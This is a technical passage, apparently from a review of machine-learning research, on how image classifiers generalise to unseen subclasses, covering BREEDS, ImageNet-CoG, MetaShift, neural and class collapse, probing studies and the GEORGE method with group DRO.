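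The benefit of adversarial training was clearer after the researchers retrained the last layer, although it depended on the network. ResNet-50 with mild adversarial training then beat the ordinary ResNet-50 on all four tasks, by 0.8 to 2.3 points, but the smaller ResNet-18 did worse with it on all four. In the published version of the paper, Santurkar and colleagues add that these methods help much less with new subclasses than with corrupted images, and conclude that new subclasses may require different approaches. This seems plausible, since learning to ignore speckle wouldn't necessarily help a network classify papillons.

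### Easier and harder splits

The size of the drop depends on which subclasses are in the source set and which are in the target set. Besides the random splits, Santurkar and colleagues made easier ones, in which source and target subclasses share a parent in the hierarchy, and harder ones, in which they lie as far apart as possible within the superclass. Users of the software can choose random ("rand"), easier ("good") or harder ("bad") splits, as described in its guide, *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*.

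Source accuracy was about the same for every type of split, but target accuracy varied a great deal and was lowest for the hard splits. These differences mostly disappeared after the researchers retrained the last layer. The hard splits therefore lowered target accuracy mainly because the original last layer, fitted to other subclasses, was a bad match for the target subclasses' features, not because the features themselves were much poorer.

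A figure such as 58% therefore depends partly on the split. Random splits also produce larger shifts in some superclasses than in others. In Entity-30, the source half of "carnivore" contains three dog breeds and a ferret, and the target half contains four more dog breeds, so the shift is small. The shift is larger for "fruit", where the source half contains strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and apples, and the target half contains acorns, buckeyes and corn.

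### How people did on the same pictures

A drop in accuracy would mean little if people could not tell that the target pictures belonged with the source pictures. To check this, Santurkar and colleagues hired people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, at $0.15 a task. Each person saw two unnamed groups of 20 pictures, each drawn from the source subclasses of one superclass, and assigned 12 new pictures to one group or the other. The researchers tested every superclass against three others chosen at random, and three people did each task.

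Annotators did only slightly worse on target subclasses than on source subclasses, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. They also did better with the repaired hierarchy than with groups taken straight from WordNet, even when the new pictures came from source subclasses. The researchers gave the same kind of two-way choice to DenseNet-121, their most accurate network, by comparing only its probabilities for the two superclasses. It did much better than the annotators on source subclasses but worse on target subclasses.

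The experiment can't show that people generalize to new subclasses while networks don't, because the target subclasses were not new to the people. Santurkar and colleagues left the groups unnamed so that annotators would rely on the pictures rather than prior knowledge. But an adult who sees 20 pictures of bloodhounds and Pekinese will think "dogs" at once and already knows that a papillon is a dog, whereas the network had never been given a papillon with any label.

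Other differences favour the network. It trained on about 1,300 pictures of each source subclass, while the annotators saw 20 pictures per superclass and had little financial reason to study them. These differences probably explain some of the network's lead on source subclasses. A fairer comparison would use categories new to both the network and the annotators, such as invented creatures, or would give the network some equivalent of a person's visual experience. Networks pretrained on large picture collections come closer to having that experience, and researchers have tested them on Living-17 and Entity-30.

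The human test shows only that the target pictures contain enough information for a person who already knows the animals and objects to put most of them in the right group. That is enough to rule out blurry pictures or incoherent groups as the main cause of the large drops in accuracy, though a two-way choice is a lenient test of disputed members.

### Tests that change something else

BREEDS changes the kind of thing in the picture. Other researchers have varied how distant the new kinds are, or kept the kind the same and changed its surroundings. Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, introduced ImageNet-CoG, which arranges unseen categories by their distance in meaning from the training categories. Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, sorted pictures of the same object by context. The designs differ in what they hold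 fixed:

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Labelled examples of the new material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS | subclasses within each superclass | superclass labels, picture collection | no, except when retraining the last layer |
| ImageNet-CoG | the categories themselves, at five distances | features, picture collection, number of categories | yes |
| MetaShift | objects and settings around the main object | the main object's label, picture collection | no |

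ImageNet-CoG starts from networks trained on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes. The full ImageNet collection has 21,841 classes, and after removing unsuitable ones, Sariyildiz and colleagues had 5,146 unseen classes to work with. They measured the distance between two classes with Lin similarity, a formula that compares what the classes have in common with how specific each one is:

similarity(a, b) = 2 · IC(nearest shared ancestor) / (IC(a) + IC(b))

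IC stands for information content and equals −log p, where p is the share of all classes that lie under a given point in the hierarchy. Suppose classes a and b each have p = 1/10,000. Their similarity is 3/4 if their nearest shared ancestor covers one class in 1,000, and 1/2 if it covers one in 100. Each unseen class's score is its similarity to the closest of the 1,000 training classes. Sariyildiz and colleagues ranked the unseen classes by this score and divided the ranking into five levels of 1,000 classes each, from nearest to farthest.

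They then froze each network's features and trained a new linear classifier on each level, with up to 1,300 labelled pictures per class. For ResNet-50, accuracy was 75.8% on the original classes, 67.9% on the nearest level, 63.1% on the next and 59.0% on the third. Accuracy fell steadily with distance from the original classes for all 31 networks in the study. Some levels might be harder for other reasons, such as containing more classes that resemble one another, so the researchers also retrained all of ResNet-50 on each level. The gap in accuracy between the retrained network and the frozen features widened with distance, which supports their view that distance is at least part of the cause.

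ImageNet-CoG measures how useful a network's existing features are for learning new labels, while BREEDS tests whether the network applies an old label to new subclasses without further training. The recovery after last-layer retraining suggests that a network could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

ImageNet-CoG also shows that gains on familiar classes needn't carry over to new ones. CutMix, which trains a network on pictures patched together from two others, brought ResNet-50 to 78.3% on the original classes, 2.5 points above the standard version. On new classes, it scored 3.1 points below the standard version at the nearest level and 4.6 below at the next. DINO, which learns features without labels, was a point behind ordinary training on the original classes but 4.2 points ahead on the third level. One possible explanation is that features learned from a fixed list of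 labels become too specialised to that list.

MetaShift keeps the main object the same and varies what appears with it. Liang and Zou took photographs from Visual Genome, in which people had labelled the objects, and grouped the pictures of each main object by what else was in them, such as cats with sinks or cats with fences. This gave 12,868 sets of pictures across 410 classes. They measured the similarity of two sets by dividing the number of shared pictures by the size of the smaller set. If 200 cat pictures include a sink, 100 include a tap and 60 include both, the overlap is 60/100, or 0.6. They then linked overlapping sets and used the resulting network to compute distances between sets.

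Liang and Zou trained a classifier to tell cats from dogs and tested it on 129 pictures of dogs near shelves. The training cats were always on sofas or beds, and only the setting of the training dogs changed. Accuracy was 84.4% after training on dogs with cabinets and beds, 60.5% with bags and boxes, 35.7% with benches and bikes, and 24.0% with boats and surfboards. In the last case, the classifier labeled about three-quarters of the test dogs as cats, presumably because it was trained on cats indoors and dogs by the water and so associated shelves with cats. Liang and Zou also tried four special training methods on the boats and surfboards set. None got above 34.1%, and none was consistently best across tasks.

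*HSFM* (2026) still uses a version of this test, with dogs on benches and bikes in the training set, but adds cats near shelves to the test set. This is an improvement because a classifier that labels everything a dog would get a perfect score on a test set of only dogs.

MetaShift tests changes in context, such as a dog appearing near a shelf, more than new subclasses. BREEDS tests both at once. Polar bears differ from black bears in colour and build, but their photographs are also full of snow and ice. When a network fails on polar bears, the benchmark doesn't show whether the bear's appearance or the background caused the error.

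### Missing attributes in one framework

Yang and colleagues describe each image as core features, which support the label, plus attributes, which can vary without changing it. They group new subclasses and new backgrounds together under attribute generalization, in which some attributes are absent from training. Three of their 12 datasets test this: Living-17; ImageNetBG, a set of ImageNet objects with altered backgrounds; and NICO++, which has 60 classes in six contexts, with some combinations missing from training.

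Standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 27.7% on Living-17, 76.8% on ImageNetBG and 35.0% on NICO++. The best results among the other methods were 33.1%, 78.2% and 38.0%, each from a different method. The method that did best on Living-17, 5.4 points above standard training, was 1.7 points below it on NICO++. With so many methods compared, some will beat standard training by luck, so the lack of a consistent winner matters more than the individual gains.

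The researchers also tried rebalancing the training data separately for the features and the last layer, so that every group or class counted equally. Rebalancing the last layer raised average worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with a spurious correlate and by 11.9 points on datasets with unequal numbers of pictures per label. On the three datasets with missing attributes, rebalancing the last layer lowered this average by 0.4 points, as did rebalancing the features.

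The framework assumes that the core features stay the same between training and testing. This is reasonable when the background changes, because a dog has the same muzzle and ears on a beach as in a kitchen. It is less obviously true when the breed changes. Treating breed as an attribute presupposes that bloodhounds, Pekinese and papillons share visible core features that non-dogs lack, and that a network could learn those features from bloodhounds and Pekinese alone.

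### Who decides what belongs

Every accuracy figure for BREEDS measures agreement with a particular hierarchy. WordNet's editors made the first version, and Santurkar and colleagues revised it using their own judgment of which classes look alike and which are equally specific. Most of the groupings are uncontroversial, such as papillons under "dog", but the published lists also put coyotes under "wolf", parking meters under "timepiece", forklifts under "truck", and knee pads and maillots (tights or swimsuits) under "footwear".

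The superclasses "fruit" and "vegetable" in Entity-30 show the difficulty best. Acorns and corn are classed as fruit, following botany, but cucumbers and squashes are classed as vegetables, following kitchen usage. A network that called an ear of corn a vegetable would be marked wrong, though most shoppers would accept the answer. The human test was unlikely to catch this. Few people would hesitate to group an acorn with strawberries rather than lorries, and because each superclass was compared with three others chosen at random, there was only about a one in five chance that fruit was ever compared with vegetables.

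Other errors make the test too easy. In Non-living-26, laptops are a source subclass and notebook computers a target subclass. In Entity-13, "corn" is in the source half of "produce" and "ear" is in the target half. In both cases, the two subclasses differ only in name. It is unclear how much the doubtful cases change the overall scores, but human accuracy drops only slightly, which suggests that they can't account for most of a 30-point fall in model accuracy.

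Sariyildiz and colleagues also built a version of their levels without WordNet, using a language model trained on Wikipedia to compare the names and descriptions of classes. ResNet-50 performed worse on the WordNet levels, particularly the three most distant. The researchers suggest that this may be because WordNet was made by experts and so captures similarity better. But worse performance is weak evidence for a better similarity ranking, because that inference assumes that more distant classes are harder, which the test was meant to find out.

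Who should decide whether a subclass belongs to a class probably depends on what the label is for. A zoologist can settle whether a coyote is a wolf, while a road authority may need to decide for itself how to classify forklifts. Researchers face the same choice when they use a hierarchy's labels for training instead of testing. Some categories also have members that look little alike. Despite the rule that groups should be visual, Entity-13 has an "instrument" superclass, with padlocks, syringes and steel drums for training and saltshakers, maracas and can openers for testing. People can see the connection because they know what these objects are used for, but a photograph of a saltshaker shows very little about its use.

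## What a network trained on coarse labels still represents about the subclasses

In the BREEDS tests, retraining only the last layer recovered more than half of the accuracy that networks had lost on new subclasses, so the networks' features must have contained much of the relevant information. This is a little surprising, because a network that only has to separate dogs from cats doesn't need to distinguish poodles from terriers, and research on the last stage of training suggests that the features for the two breeds should become nearly identical.

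### Neural collapse

Developers often keep training a network after it labels every training picture correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that during this stage the features of all training pictures with the same label converge to nearly a single point, a phenomenon they named neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, a poodle and a terrier both labeled "dog" in the training set would have identical features.

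The usual measure of this convergence is called NC1:

NC1 = (1/C) · Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

C is the number of labels. The matrix Σ_W measures how far the features of individual pictures are from the average for their label, and Σ_B measures how far those label averages are from the overall average. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which works like dividing by Σ_B, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the result. NC1 is therefore the spread within labels relative to the spread between them. It is zero when every picture has the average features for its label.

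A network can still distinguish the subclasses when NC1 is small. Suppose an invented network has a single feature, equal to 1.01 for poodles, 0.99 for terriers, −0.99 for Persian cats and −1.01 for Siamese cats, all equally common. The dogs average 1 and the cats −1. The variance within each label is 0.01², or 0.0001, and the variance between labels is 1, so NC1 is 0.00005. The network has almost completely collapsed by this measure, yet a cut-off at 1 separates poodles from terriers perfectly. This is possible because NC1 measures how much variation is left within a label, regardless of whether that variation follows the subclasses.

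The mathematical theory of neural collapse doesn't settle whether subclass information survives either. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) point out in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that most of it assumes training can set each picture's features freely, so the best features depend only on the labels and not on what the pictures show. In practice, the amount of collapse varies greatly by dataset. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that variation within labels is about 10⁻⁴ of the variation between labels on handwritten digits, but exceeds it on a reduced version of ImageNet.

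### Ten classes recovered from five labels

To test whether a network trained on coarse labels still represents the subclasses, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs into five superclasses: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until it made no errors on the training pictures, and confirmed that NC1 had fallen as the theory predicts.

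The average squared distance between features, measured for each pair of original classes, was still smaller among dogs than between dogs and airplanes at the end of training. Under full collapse, the two distances would be equal. Early in training, the features formed ten groups, one for each original class, which later drew together into five.

The researchers then tried to recover the ten classes without using their labels:

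1. They took the features of the training pictures in each superclass and reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
2. They used k-means to divide each superclass into two clusters.
3. They treated these ten clusters as labels and trained a linear classifier on the original features, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.
4. They tested this classifier on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, trying each possible match between clusters and class names and keeping the best.

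Accuracy was above 93%, about the same as for a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Since these were new pictures, the remaining structure can't have been a quirk of the training set. The procedure did rely on knowing that each superclass had exactly two subclasses, which a developer with real data usually wouldn't know.

The researchers also trained a network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The original classes still appeared as separate groups in a plot of one superclass and in the distances between classes, but neither shows how accurately a classifier could have told the classes apart by then.

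The similarity of the images affected the features when the labels were too fine as well as when they were too coarse. When the researchers randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two labels, the features first formed ten groups. They later spread towards twenty, but the two halves of each original class stayed closer to each other than to any other group.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu also proved a version of the result for a small network trained on four well-separated clusters of points with two labels. After training, the network's features are much more similar for points in the same cluster than for points in different clusters with the same label. The proof covers only a limited number of training steps, so it doesn't establish that this structure lasts if training continues.

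### Subclasses that look alike

This experiment paired classes arbitrarily, which makes the hidden classes unusually easy to separate. A dog and an airplane have so little in common that the network probably had to learn different cues for each. Real superclasses contain similar subclasses, and a network may be able to recognise both a poodle and a terrier by the same muzzle and ears.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu therefore repeated the test with the 20 standard superclasses of CIFAR-100. In the features for one group of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed with each other but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among invertebrates, crabs and lobsters were mixed, while the other three subclasses were more distinct. When the researchers merged the 100 classes into 20 random superclasses, the original classes separated much better. They judged this from t-SNE plots, which can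 exaggerate the gaps between groups, but the pattern is plausible. It also implies that the 93% figure is a poor guide to how well one could recover subclasses such as two kinds of hip fracture.

In further checks on CIFAR-10, described in the appendices, pairing the classes at random gave the same pattern, as did using a different network design, DenseNet-121. But VGG-18's features showed no separation between the two classes in a superclass, even early in training, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The strength of the structure also depended on the learning rate and on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Whether a network's features separate subclasses therefore depends on its design and training as well as on the images.

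### Class collapse in contrastive training

The networks above learned by producing a score for each label. Supervised contrastive learning instead trains the features directly, by comparing pictures. For a picture x, another picture x⁺ with the same label, and pictures x⁻ with other labels, the loss in Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), *Perfectly Balanced*, is

−log [ s(x, x⁺) / ( s(x, x⁺) + Σ s(x, x⁻) ) ], where s(a, b) = exp( f(a) · f(b) / τ )

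averaged over all the x⁺. The product f(a) · f(b) is larger for pictures with more similar features, and τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss falls as pictures with the same label move together and pictures with different labels move apart. Earlier work had shown that it is lowest when all pictures with the same label have identical features, a state known as class collapse.

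Chen and colleagues studied how this affects coarse-to-fine transfer, in which researchers train a network on superclass labels, freeze its features, and then train a linear probe to tell the subclasses apart. Such transfer is useful in practice because fine labels are expensive. *Grafit* (2020), which presents an early method for the task, mentions that it is hard to find enough pictures of rare classes and that specialists are needed to label them.

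Chen and colleagues proved that if the features of the training pictures have collapsed, the coarse-to-fine error approaches its maximum of 1 as the numbers of training pictures and labelled subclass examples grow. Their definition of error is strict, because an answer counts as correct only if the probe gives the right subclass at least γ times the probability of the wrong one, with γ above 1. Collapsed features give two subclasses equal probabilities, so every answer counts as an error, even though guessing between the two would be right half the time.

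The analysis also assumes an infinitely powerful encoder, meaning that the part of the network that computes features can assign any features to any picture, regardless of what it looks like. Swapping the features of a poodle and a terrier would then leave the loss unchanged. Real networks have less freedom and tend to give similar pictures similar features, which is one reason they can still represent subclasses after training on only coarse labels.

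The experiments in the same paper show how far real networks are from total collapse, in which all pictures with one label have identical features. A probe could then predict only one subclass per label, so with two labels and ten equally common subclasses, it would be right at most 20% of the time. The table compares this limit with the probe's accuracy after three kinds of training.

| Dataset | Superclasses / subclasses | Ceiling under total collapse | Supervised contrastive | Contrastive without labels | Modified training |
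|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 / 10 | 20% | 51.8% | 77.6% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 / 100 | 20% | 56.1% | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100, uneven subclasses | 20 / 100 | depends on the mix | 49.8% | 56.4% | 59.7% |
| MNIST (digits) | 2 / 10 | about 20% | 95.4% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 67 / 200 | about 34% | 43.9% | 44.9% | 49.6% |

Supervised contrastive training exceeded the ceiling that complete collapse would impose, wherever that ceiling can be calculated, so the features had not completely collapsed on the test images. Training without any labels did better on all five datasets, so coarse labels made the subclasses harder to identify from the features.

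Chen and colleagues made two changes to supervised contrastive training that together raised its result by 11.1 points on average. The gain was 27.3 points on CIFAR-10 and averaged 7.0 on the other four datasets. The first change was a loss term that pushes apart pictures with the same label while keeping altered copies of the same picture together. The second was to add features from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a picture and then reconstruct it, to the original features. The autoencoder alone beat supervised contrastive training by 8.4 points on average, so much of the improvement may come from adding features that had never collapsed rather than from preventing the collapse.

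### Conditions that prevent class collapse

A more exact account of prevention came in 2025. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, considered a loss that gives weight 1 − α to the supervised part and weight α to a part that ignores labels and treats each picture as a class of its own. Suppose there are m labels with a large number of pictures each. At the lowest possible loss, the features avoid collapse if and only if

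α > m / ( m − 1 + exp( m / ((m − 1)τ) ) )

With ten labels, α must be above 0.549 when τ is 0.5, and above 0.804 when τ is 0.9. At τ = 0.1, a common setting, the formula gives a minimum of only about 0.00015. If each label has only n pictures, α must also be greater than 1/n, which can be the stricter condition in small batches.

A network can avoid collapse in this sense and still not preserve the subclasses. In the arrangement that minimizes the loss, any two pictures with the same label are equally similar, so a poodle is no closer to another poodle than to a terrier. Something else has to connect pictures that look alike for the features to group poodles together. In support of this, Chen and colleagues' networks did 35.4 points worse on coarse-to-fine transfer when trained without data augmentation (altered copies of the training pictures), even though the features were still spread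 out.

Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with different values of α and tested linear probes on 11 other datasets. Average accuracy was 68.0% with α = 0, where the variance within labels was only 0.014. It peaked at 69.1% with α = 0.5 and a variance of 0.133, then fell to 63.1% with α = 1 and a variance of 0.830. Some spread within labels helped, but the near-collapse at α = 0 lowered accuracy by only about one point from the peak. The loss may be larger for subclasses of the training labels, which this test did not measure.

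Lee and colleagues also criticise the term that Chen and colleagues added to push apart pictures with the same label. Minimising that term alone can leave pictures with different labels more similar to each other than pictures with the same label. Lee and colleagues recommend the ordinary label-free loss instead.

A network can also be trained to form its own subclasses. In *Subclass Distillation* (2020), Müller, Kornblith and Hinton merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two superclasses of five and added a loss that encouraged the network to divide each superclass confidently into varied parts. The network recovered the original classes with high accuracy when given the right number of parts, and the same method worked on handwritten digits.

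### Why some networks keep subclasses that others lose

A network can collapse each class on its training pictures and still separate the subclasses of new ones, so the Coarse CIFAR-10 result need not contradict the theorem about class collapse. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) proved that this can happen in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, for a simple linear model and a variant of the supervised contrastive loss. Every solution with the lowest loss gives all training examples with the same label identical features, but at least one such solution allows nearly perfect separation of subclasses on new examples.

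This is possible because each training example has random details of its own. When each example has more measurements than there are training examples, a model can use those details to cancel the difference between a particular poodle and a particular terrier. New pictures have different details, so the difference reappears. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran had already found in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) that neural collapse occurred on training pictures but not on test pictures.

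Other solutions with the same loss lose the subclasses. Xue and colleagues proved that when the two subclasses are balanced around zero, a linear probe on the solution with the smallest weights distinguishes them no better than chance. Ordinary training tends to find simple solutions, which they suspect is why networks often lose the subclasses.

How much subclass information a network keeps also depends on how long it trains. When Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 with the supervised contrastive loss, a probe's accuracy on the 100 subclasses rose for about 200 epochs and then fell. Superclass accuracy never dropped, so a developer monitoring only that would have missed the decline. Final subclass accuracy was 26.1%, close to the 20% maximum possible if the network represented all subclasses of a superclass identically. Combining the supervised loss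 with a label-free one raised it to 41.4%.

Chen and colleagues had obtained 56.1% on the same superclasses and subclasses with a closely related loss, so training details other than the type of loss must matter a great deal. Training length can't be the whole explanation either, since subclasses remained visible in Coarse CIFAR-10 after 1,000 epochs. That experiment used an ordinary label-scoring loss and merged classes that looked very different. Nobody has varied the loss, the training length and the similarity of the subclasses in a single experiment, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

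How much subclass information can be read from a network also depends on the layer. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to recognise one property of a picture while other properties varied independently. The irrelevant properties became harder to read than in an untrained network but stayed readable above chance, less so in later layers. These properties differ somewhat from subclasses because they give no information about the label, whereas knowing that a dog is a poodle is enough to determine its label.

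*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compared how well different layers transfer to eight new datasets. In one network, a late layer with an NC1 of 0.09 had an average transfer error of 84%, while an earlier layer with an NC1 of 3.79 had an error of 57%. In a network that used the paper's own method, the earlier layer had a lower NC1, 2.18, and an error of 42%. Within each network, the less collapsed layer (the one with the higher NC1) transferred better, but NC1 did not predict which network's earlier layer transferred better.

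Coarse training can even improve some finer distinctions. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet pictures, using 2 to 64 labels in place of the usual 1,000. Networks trained with as few as eight labels matched people's judgments of object similarity better than networks trained with all 1,000. The judgments covered 1,854 kinds of object, far more than the coarsely trained networks had labels for.

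Mehta and Bonner compared brain activity with whichever layer of each network matched it best, which was not necessarily the last. They made most of their coarse labels from the features of other trained networks. Networks trained on labels based on raw pixel values had features that resembled brain activity less than an untrained network's did, so it matters which images the labels group together as well as how many labels there are.

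### Language models

A language model learns to predict the next word or part of a word. Long passages rarely occur twice in the training data, so each usually has only one correct continuation. Neural collapse theory would then predict features that depend on that continuation and ignore other similarities between passages. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) found that properties associated with neural collapse emerge as language models grow and train for longer.

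*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studied this in artificial languages with known hidden categories. In the simplest language, each input combined one of two colours with one of four shapes, which gave eight labels such as "red circle". Early in training, the features of red circles were more similar to those of red squares than to those of blue squares. This structure faded over 10,000 epochs, most completely in the largest models, which had also acquired it most completely. Earlier layers could retain it.

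Zhao and colleagues suggest that the structure Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found in image classifiers may be a similar temporary phase. That is possible, but Zhao and colleagues mainly measured similarities between labels, such as red circle and red square, rather than subclasses within one label. Their work is closer to the experiment that split each CIFAR-10 class in two than to the one that merged classes. Language models also usually see most of their training text only once, so it is unclear whether they ever reach the late stage at which the structure disappeared.

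Large language models can represent coarse and fine distinctions together. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) examined seven models using texts that people had labelled with 28 emotions. In every model, the features clustered most clearly into two groups, but they also varied in many other ways related to emotion, so the finer distinctions remained.

### Separable, readable and used

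Three claims about subclasses are easy to confuse. The first is that the subclasses are separable, meaning their features differ enough for some boundary to divide them. The second is that a probe can distinguish them, meaning a simple classifier trained on labelled examples finds a boundary that also works on new pictures. The third is that the original classifier uses the difference, so its answer would change if the difference changed.

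A probe's success doesn't show that the network learned the distinction in training. In *Sparse Methods for Vector Embeddings of TPC Data* (2025), researchers trained a network to sort particle tracks into two classes, then probed it for three kinds of particle event. The probe reached an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.85 on the features of an untrained network. Much of the information was already available in the input, and training made it somewhat easier to extract.

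A probe's high accuracy also does not show that the classifier uses the distinction between subclasses. In the invented example with poodles at 1.01 and terriers at 0.99, a probe can separate them with a cut-off at 1, but the dog-or-cat classifier has its cut-off at 0 and gives both the same answer. Similarly, the high accuracy on Coarse CIFAR-10 came from a new linear classifier, since the original five-label layer had no separate outputs for dogs and airplanes. To test whether the classifier uses the distinction, researchers would have to change the features along the direction that separates the subclasses and check whether the predicted superclass changes.

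In BREEDS, where the target subclasses were absent from training, the network contained readable information about the superclass itself that its original last layer did not use properly.

Language models show the same gap between what a probe can read and what affects an answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with the answers of six language models, before and after the additional training that turns a model into an assistant. The models had to judge whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Probes read the correct answer almost perfectly in every model, but several models answered poorly until the additional training corrected the problem.

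On another task, telling human-written German texts from AI-written ones, the probes again did well, but the models' answers were poor and often ranked the texts in reverse. The additional training made the answers worse on average. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data. Its answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became reversed on chat messages, where they followed a probe trained on news. The model had learned to use information already in its features, but in a way that suited news and gave the wrong answers for chat.

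## Finding hidden subclasses and training for the worst one

If a network's features still separate unlabelled subclasses, developers may be able to recover those subclasses and use them in training. Sohoni and colleagues' algorithm, GEORGE, does this by clustering one network's features into likely subclasses, then training a second network to do well on whichever one it handles worst.

### How GEORGE works

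GEORGE needs only pictures and their superclass labels:

1. Train a network on the superclasses in the usual way, by minimizing average loss.
2. Compute the features of every training picture and compress them to one or two numbers per picture.
3. Within each superclass, divide the pictures into clusters with similar numbers.
4. Treat each cluster as a subclass and train a new network with group DRO.
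5. From that second training run, keep the version of the network that does best on its worst cluster of validation pictures, a set held back from training.

Group DRO looks for the network f that minimizes

max over c of (1/n_c) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where n_c is the number of training pictures in group c and the sum covers only those pictures. Each group's loss is an average over its own members, so on Waterbirds the smallest group, with 56 pictures, counts as much as the largest, with 3,498. GEORGE uses its clusters as the groups.

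A low training loss on 56 pictures is a poor guide to performance on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues trained one network whose accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures for the smallest Waterbirds group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. They therefore proposed adding C/√n_c to each group's loss, where n_c is the number of training pictures in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. The added term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. Developers must also keep the network from fitting every training picture. With a strong penalty on large weights, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds, while average-loss training with the same penalty reached 21.3%.

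Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and a rare subclass that the classifier gets wrong is likely to form a small cluster. They therefore try two to ten clusters per superclass and choose the number with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer pictures are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. They then usually split each cluster into five and keep any piece that scores better than before and isn't tiny. Using too many clusters can reduce accuracy on the worst subclass. On a handwritten-digit task, that accuracy was 96.3% with five clusters per superclass and 90.8% with a hundred.

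### Hard subclasses and rare subclasses

Sohoni and colleagues distinguish two causes of poor performance on a subclass, inherent hardness and imbalance. They define inherent hardness as the lowest worst-subclass error that any classifier of a given type can reach. Only a more flexible type of classifier or more informative inputs can reduce it.

Imbalance is the cause that group DRO can address. The straight-line example, with a large positive subclass around (4, 4) and a rare one around (−4, 2), shows how average-loss training neglects the rare one. If α is the rare subclass's share and s is the score that the line gives to the centre of each subclass, the average loss on the positive superclass is roughly

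(1 − α) · log(1 + e^(−s_large)) + α · log(1 + e^(−s_rare))

As α shrinks, the first term dominates, and the best line tilts towards the rare subclass by an amount of order α. When α is small enough, this tilt is too small to put (−4, 2) on the correct side. Worst-subclass accuracy is then O(α), meaning at most a constant times α, whereas under group DRO it is 1 − O(α).

This result describes the limit. How rare a subclass must be before average-loss training misclassifies it depends on the cap on the weights. If the squares of the two weights can add up to at most 1, training misclassifies the rare subclass when its share is 0.1% but classifies it correctly at 1%. With a much tighter cap, training can misclassify a subclass that makes up 20% of its superclass.

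### Why errors help to reveal a subclass

GEORGE relies on the argument that two subclasses with different error rates must be partly separable. Suppose a network classifies one subclass with 90% accuracy and another with 60%. Among 100 pictures of each, it gets 10 of the first and 40 of the second wrong, so 80% of the errors come from the second subclass. Sorting the pictures by whether the network classified them correctly therefore roughly separates the subclasses.

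A classifier's errors are a much rougher guide to a rare subclass. If the weaker subclass makes up only 50 of 1,000 pictures, it contributes 20 errors and the stronger one 95, so only 17% of the errors come from the weaker subclass. GEORGE's clusters have the same weakness. On Waterbirds, one cluster always contained at least 91% of the water birds on land, but these could be as little as 19% of the cluster. For blond men in CelebA, the corresponding figures were 88% and 14%.

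On these two datasets, GEORGE clusters pictures by a single number, their position relative to the boundary between the labels. This amounts to picking out the pictures that the first network got wrong or nearly wrong, an approach Sohoni and colleagues call crude but effective. It requires the first network to make some errors on its training pictures, so they penalised large weights heavily in that network too.

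### How much GEORGE helps

The table shows worst-subclass accuracy on four tasks, except for the skin-lesion task, where it shows AUC. The training set for the digit task omits 95% of the 8s. The skin-lesion task uses the ISIC collection, and the AUCs are for telling malignant lesions from benign ones that doctors could diagnose only with a biopsy.

| Task | Standard training | GEORGE | Group DRO with true subclass labels |
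|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| Digits, below 5 or not | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| CelebA, blond or not | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| ISIC, benign or malignant | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |

GEORGE reduced worst-subclass error by 22% on average, compared with 51% for group DRO with true subclass labels. The often-quoted maximum gain of 22 percentage points comes from a separate result on Waterbirds, where accuracy rose from 60.7% to 83.3% when Sohoni and colleagues chose among versions of the network using validation pictures with a larger share of the rare subclasses. In their main comparison, the largest gain was 13.4 points, on CelebA.

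Even that gain may have had little to do with the clusters. Sohoni and colleagues also ran group DRO with the superclasses as groups and with random groups, and they report that GEORGE did poorly on CelebA even compared with these. Its clusters on that dataset matched the real subclasses poorly. When they clustered features from BiT, a network pretrained on a huge collection of pictures, worst-subclass accuracy rose to 87.3%, almost as high as with the true subclass labels. At least 93% of the pictures in one cluster of blond faces were now of men.

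However, BiT features did worse than the original features on the other three tasks, and clustering them never separated out the 8s. The silhouette score didn't help in choosing between the two sets of features, since it was lower for BiT even on CelebA. A developer would need at least a few subclass labels to know which features to cluster.

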